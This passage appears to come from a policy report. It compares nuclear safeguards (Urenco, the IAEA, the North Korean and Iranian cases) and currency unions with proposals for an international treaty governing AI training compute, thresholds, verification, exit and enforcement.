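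Member states kept their military programmes out of the Euratom system. Article 84 exempts material from safeguards if a state is processing it for defence or has placed it in a military establishment. Common ownership covers only material under safeguards, so Euratom does not own France's weapons material either. Governments also decide whether to have nuclear power. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France gets most of its electricity from nuclear energy.

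### Urenco and the vetoes of three governments

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall. Each machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant connects thousands of them. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges in the 1960s, and in March 1970 they agreed in the Dutch town of Almelo to combine their work. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the resulting company, Urenco, and two German energy companies own the remaining third.

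A Joint Committee, with one representative of each government, supervises the collaboration and takes every decision unanimously. According to the treaty text in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), each government can therefore veto:

- exports of equipment or enriched uranium to countries outside the partnership;
- the transfer or licensing of centrifuge technology outside the three countries;
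- changes in which companies take part;
- the location of major plants;
- research programmes that the governments finance jointly.

The Netherlands can thus block a large enrichment plant in Germany, whereas EuroHPC members cannot block a supercomputer that a neighbour builds with its own money. In return, no partner may enrich uranium commercially with centrifuges outside the collaboration. A partner that wants to start new commercial research on centrifuges must first offer the programme to the joint company, which has four months to accept.

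Under the treaty, Urenco must make its best efforts to fill orders from customers in the partner countries, and must fill them if the customers or their government provide whatever finance is missing.

A veto is hard to use when the partners badly want the sale. In the late 1970s Dutch politicians objected to a contract to supply Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They wanted stricter conditions on the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would produce. Britain and West Germany pressed for the sale, and the Dutch government eventually let it go ahead.

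If neither the committee nor the governments can settle a dispute, any government involved can ask for binding arbitration. But another partner can block arbitration by objecting on security grounds, so the most sensitive disputes may have no legal solution.

The joint plants may not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. The ban applies even to Britain, which already had nuclear weapons when it signed, but Britain's separate military programme stayed under national control. Since July 1981 any partner has been free to leave with a year's notice. It would still have to observe the treaty's rules on weapons, safeguards and secrecy until the governments agreed on replacements.

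These rules cannot stop an individual from leaving with the designs. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch subcontractor and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco now has a plant in New Mexico on a "black box" basis, so the Americans can operate the centrifuges without learning how to make them.

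### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this material but leaves it with its owners. Some researchers propose the agency as a model for governing AI.

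Inspectors start from the plant's own records. For each accounting period they calculate:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and ends with 217 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The difference could be due to measurement error, plutonium stuck in the pipes, or theft. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

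The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It includes an allowance for losses in manufacturing. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it had already prepared everything else:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
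|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound, 1–3 months in used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times help determine how often inspectors visit, because inspectors need to detect missing material before it can be made into a bomb. Critics have long argued that the quantities are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and a more advanced design needs less.

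Accounting is also much less precise at large plants. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Such measurements could not reliably reveal the loss of enough plutonium for a single bomb, so the seals and cameras are essential.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other on-site checks. Its safeguards cover over 1,300 facilities and other locations. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the recognised nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards voluntarily and only at selected facilities, from which they can withdraw material. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only for particular items.

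#### Access after Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted regular inspections, and the IAEA had found nothing seriously wrong with its declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly, in buildings they had not been entitled to see. Their job had been to confirm that Iraq's declarations were correct, and they had few means of finding out whether they were complete.

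The IAEA began a reform in 1993 that made fuller use of its existing powers. New powers needed the consent of each state, so in 1997 its board approved a model for an "Additional Protocol" that states could sign. The protocol requires a government to declare more, including uranium mines, research related to nuclear fuel and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can request access to any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also take samples from surfaces, since dust can reveal enrichment that stopped years ago.

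According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had brought an Additional Protocol into force by the end of June 2025. In a state without one, the agency can check the material the state has declared but is much less likely to find a secret plant.

States have kept much of their control under this system. They own and operate their plants, and the NPT does not forbid them to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. They can refuse individual inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023. The IAEA cannot force its way into a building. If a government refuses access, the agency's board can find it in breach and report it to the Security Council, but any further pressure has to come from other governments.

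### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, so it might have more than it declared. When the IAEA asked to see two sites that probably held the waste, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

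Article X of the NPT lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons, but nobody has to approve them. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

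That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the council imposed no nuclear sanctions until after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006. The standard safeguards agreement applies only while a state belongs to the NPT, so a country can acquire nuclear technology as a member and then leave with it. On paper, a partner that leaves Urenco is still bound by its duties.

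### Iran's refusal of access

Iran has so far remained in the NPT while keeping inspectors away from most of its nuclear material. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and a rule that requires states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. Partly as a result, the IAEA does not know the exact location of Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan.

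On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the board's finding to June 2026 and links it to Iran's conduct after the strikes, but the IAEA's own documents show that it came first.)

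The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution demanding information about the country's uranium. A second American and Israeli attack, on 28 February 2026, interrupted inspections again.

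#### The missing uranium

The most worrying material is uranium enriched to 60%. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it just before the first strikes, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The estimated stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

Enriching uranium from 60% to weapons grade would take relatively little work. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 60% enrichment, it has two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, and at 90%, one for every nine. Enrichment to 60% therefore removes almost all of the uranium-238.

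The IAEA no longer knows where all this uranium is or how much of it survived the bombing. It believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium, but they cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

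#### Whether a state can suspend inspections

Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argues that the agency cannot demand access to threatened sites while refusing to condemn the strikes on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Russia and China support Iran's demand for guarantees against further attacks.

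In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. They also cite the IAEA's judgement that no technical or safety problem prevents inspectors from visiting the damaged sites in Iran.

Iran has understandable reasons to fear that telling inspectors where its uranium is would help an attacker find it, but this does not explain its refusal to admit them to undamaged facilities. The IAEA lists 13 facilities that the June 2025 strikes did not affect. Three are units at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and inspectors have visited none of the other ten since the second war began.

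The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants, but they also made verification worse. Inspectors could account for about 98% of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes and can now account for none of it.

#### The referral and the threat to leave

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The agency's statute requires such a report after a finding of non-compliance, but evidently leaves the board some choice about when to send it. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion piece, counts three earlier occasions when the board put it off.

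The council can impose binding measures only with nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. After the board's previous referral, in 2006, the permanent members agreed on demands and then on sanctions. In 2026 the same procedure will probably produce neither, because Russia and China oppose the referral itself.

In a report on 13 November the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors to Iran, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported the same day that Iranian politicians were discussing withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Ten days later the head of the parliament's security commission said that bills to leave the treaty were ready and needed only a decision by the country's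 leadership, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

If Iran gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its safeguards agreement would lapse three months later, and the IAEA would lose its main legal basis for inspecting the country's nuclear sites. Six older Security Council resolutions, restored in September 2025, would still require Iran to stop enriching uranium and let the agency verify that it had stopped. Iran disputes that these resolutions are in force.

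## Which lessons from money and nuclear material apply to computing power

Proposals for governing AI often borrow from nuclear agreements but rarely from monetary arrangements. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) compare reliance on American and Chinese AI with reliance on a dominant currency in *Programmable Sovereignty*. Agarwala (2026) argues in *The Monetary Order of the AI Age* that sales of American AI services in dollars strengthen the dollar, much as oil sales did. Both works concern countries that depend on another country's currency rather than countries that share one. The literature seems to lack comparisons with currency unions, so the parallels below with the euro, the rouble zone and the Eastern Caribbean dollar are this report's own inferences.

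### An atomic agency for AI

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" dates from mid-2023, when the UN Secretary-General was among its supporters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and an agreement on advanced chips modelled on the NPT.

Belfield accepts critics' objection that AI is intangible software in the case of a finished model, but replies that training one requires very expensive equipment. If current trends continue, the largest training runs in 2030 will use five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Belfield also responds to critics who call the IAEA a failure, arguing that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations.

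*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends the first objection, arguing that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but the abilities of an AI model have no physical equivalent. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that AI may develop faster than institutions can respond, and that no event has united governments as the bombing of Hiroshima did.

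Belfield and the critics are partly talking about different things. Inspectors can count chips, but governments want to limit what models can do. The quantity of plutonium is closely linked to the danger it poses, because 8 kg will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, whereas what a model trained with a given amount of compute can do changes every year.

### How quickly a compute threshold ages

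Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, through better algorithms and better data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a run exactly at a fixed threshold can, after t years, match one that took g^t times as much compute when the rule began. That advantage reaches a factor of ten after:

years = 1 ÷ log10(g)

Estimates of g vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts it at about 3.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests of ability into one scale and gets about 6 from its main method. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 from one method, but its overall guess is 20. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study that found 2 to 6.

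| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the advantage is tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 3.3 years to 15 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 22 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× (probably 2× to 50×) | 12 months (3.3 years to 7 months) |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20× | 9 months |
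| MIRI, one method | 60× | 7 months |

(A tenfold saving in compute does not make a model ten times as capable. It brings abilities that used to need ten times the compute within the limit.)

Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to match a given training run falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a run just inside the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would after one year match a run of 10^25 FLOP today, which is the AI Act's threshold. The draft's allowance for unmonitored chips would also permit more capable runs over time. Sixteen H100s running all year at 40% of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. After two years of tenfold annual savings, that would be worth 2 × 10^25 FLOP today.

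These figures are shaky because developers publish little about their training compute. There are also two reasons to think that a cap would slow the ageing. First, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the savings between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations that help large runs much more than small ones. If so, small runs gain less than the averages suggest, and the savings would shrink if runs stopped growing. But the paper extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger. Second, some of the measured savings come from distilling larger models, and under a cap developers could distil only the large models that already exist.

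Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to fall. One meant to cover only frontier models has to rise, because the compute used to train them has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

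### Chips, owners and sites

Chips lose value within years, while plutonium stays usable for far longer. According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar spent on AI chips buys doubles every 1.7 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. A country that cannot buy new chips therefore falls behind even if it keeps all its old ones, whereas a country with enough plutonium for a bomb needs no further deliveries.

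Private companies also own most of the chips. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, more than 60 times that of JUPITER. The governments that created the euro pooled the powers of their own central banks, whereas a compute treaty would mostly restrict the property of companies, which can lobby against it or move some of their work to a country that has not joined.

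Finally, developers can spread training over several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents. In one project the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognise. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training, but Scher and Thiergart think sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. They recommend tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres.

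### When breaking the limit pays

A small republic in the rouble zone that created credit kept the goods it bought, while most of the inflation fell on the other republics. A cap on training would create a similar temptation, because a developer that secretly exceeded it would have the better model to itself, while an accident could harm everyone. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state that slows its AI development unilaterally risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any lasting restraint needs international verification.

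Different members would be most tempted to cheat, though. Small republics gained most from abusing the rouble, whereas the United States and China have the most chips and could gain most from breaching a cap on training. Russia could also protect itself by refusing the other republics' roubles, but no country can refuse the effects of a dangerous model that someone else has trained.

Free-riding becomes less attractive if members have to pay for what they use. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would cap the total compute for such runs and issue permits, and independent evaluators would decide how many each developer needed. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP might need permits for 5 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer had strong safeguards, or 2 × 10^26 if it had weak ones. Random audits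 and rising penalties would enforce the system.

Christoph acknowledges that compute is not itself a harm, and that developers might split up their runs to avoid needing permits. Trading permits also creates a problem that carbon markets don't have. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so it does not matter if one factory buys all the permits. But one run of 10^26 FLOP would probably produce a more capable model than any of ten separate runs of 10^25 FLOP, so a compute permit market would still need a limit on each run. The market might make safety work worth paying for, but it could not replace inspections.

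### One threshold, unequal effects

The European Central Bank's single interest rate can be too high for one euro country and too low for another. A single compute cap would also affect countries unequally. Countries whose companies had already trained leading models could keep using them, while countries that hoped to catch up would lose the chance.

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) expects most countries to reject binding rules unless they also gain access to the technology. His precedent is Article IV of the NPT, which promises members cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology, but he warns that many poorer countries feel they never received it. He therefore wants early funding for access, through regional computing centres, help with adapting open models, and public money for new ones such as Switzerland's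 Apertus. Christoph would use revenue from permit auctions for similar purposes.

Compute is easier to share safely than nuclear technology, because a country can rent time in a monitored data centre without receiving the chips. A country that has learned to enrich uranium keeps that knowledge even if it leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a promise of a fixed number of chips would lose much of its value within four years. A guaranteed share of computing time, like the one EuroHPC gives host countries, would hold its value longer if it also covered new machines. Urenco has a stricter obligation to its partners, because it must fill their orders.

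Stauffacher proposes a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP combined with evidence of exceptional ability, which would reduce the need for compensation. JUPITER would take four months to reach even the lower figure, so few countries outside the United States and China would soon have a training run to give up. The MIRI draft's cap is at least a hundred times lower and would require much more compensation.

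### Dependence on a supplier in a crisis

Greece's experience in 2015 shows the drawback of rented access. Its government still had every legal power over its banks but could not supply them with euros. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* makes the same distinction for AI, where a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may remain formally sovereign while losing practical control over them.

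A dispute in June 2026 showed how fast this can happen, though it concerned models and not chips. On the evening of 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). But Washington lifted the order on 30 June after talks with Anthropic about security, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

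The comparison with Greece holds less well for chips. The speed of the damage depends on what the supplier withholds:

| What the supplier withholds | When the effect becomes serious |
|---|---|
| A model on the supplier's servers | Within hours |
| Central-bank money during a bank run | Within days |
| Maintenance of chipmaking machines | After 12 to 18 months, by one estimate |
| New AI chips | After a few years |

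A government that already has a data centre full of chips has time to negotiate or find another supplier. It would lose that time if the chips needed regular permission from abroad to keep working.

García-Herrero and Dutta recommend that countries pool enough compute to keep essential services running if a supplier withdraws. They accept that this would make dependence reversible but not end it. The pool would also need models whose weights its members held, because spare chips would not let them run a model that is available only on Anthropic's servers. García-Herrero and Dutta consider dependence on AI worse than dependence on a currency, partly because countries can switch the currency of their trade contracts fairly cheaply. That is true of contracts priced in dollars, but Greece could not have replaced the euro nearly as easily.

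### Large cases at the centre, the rest at home

The ECB supervises large banks directly and leaves most small ones to national authorities. Nuclear agreements divide the work by task, with the IAEA checking material while national regulators handle plant safety. Either arrangement could leave most AI policy with national governments.

Stauffacher bases his proposal on the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on extra requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and kept control of the rest. Regulators identify these banks by size and other features, such as how closely connected they are to the rest of the system. In his version for AI, binding international rules would cover only extreme risks from the most powerful models. Voluntary technical standards would come below that, and each country would decide everything else.

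The international bank standards are a weaker precedent for a binding treaty than they appear, because they have no legal force until each country writes them into its own law. Size thresholds are also easier to apply to banks, which cannot easily hide most of their balance sheets, than to training runs, which developers can divide. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft requires approval. A developer could also train a large model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one below the threshold.

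A central supervisor would need to add up computation across sites and cloud companies, so the cloud companies would have to share customer data. It would also need the power to supervise some cases below the size threshold, as the ECB can with banks and the European Commission can with AI models. For AI, this power may matter more than the threshold, since a small training run today may produce a model as capable as one that took a large run two years ago.

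### Exit and enforcement against the strongest

The parties to the NPT still disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The Eastern Caribbean treaty avoids such a dispute by requiring a year's notice and setting out a procedure for settling debts. A compute treaty would need exit terms for both chips and models. Chips are the easier problem because the remaining members could stop supplying a state that left, and its existing chips would soon be out of date.

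Models are much harder to recover. Barnett notes that training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and other governments could not verify that a state had deleted every copy. The MIRI draft would make a departing member disable its larger chip clusters, which would hinder new training but would not remove a model it had already copied abroad. Exit terms can therefore work only if the treaty has kept members from training models that other members would fear.

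Currency unions offer some evidence that not everything has to be settled at the start. The euro began without central bank supervision or a promise to support government bonds, and its members added both after a crisis. They could do so because the damage, though severe, was mostly repairable. Barnett classes a state's refusal of inspections as reversible too, but thinks it almost impossible to undo the release of a dangerous model or the discovery of a more efficient training method. He works at MIRI, which wants governments to restrain AI soon, but the distinction seems sound, since nobody can withdraw a method that thousands of people have read.

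Enforcement against the strongest members is the least promising part. France and Germany escaped the euro's deficit procedure in 2003, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that states with a Security Council veto can protect themselves and their allies from nuclear sanctions. It recommends that AI institutions prevent powerful members from shielding themselves and their allies in this way. But those members can refuse to join, as the Soviet Union did when Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishment. The MIRI draft instead lets the United States and China each block inspections on their own territory.

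A compromise would be a penalty that takes effect automatically unless most members vote to stop it. If a state refused an inspection, for instance, the others could suspend deliveries of chips and chipmaking equipment after 30 days. Unlike the EU's deficit fines, which have a similar voting rule, the penalty should not require an official to propose it. A suspension would hurt even the United States, because its companies rely on Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Dutch machines. But Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands may not dare to enforce it, since all three rely on American military protection.
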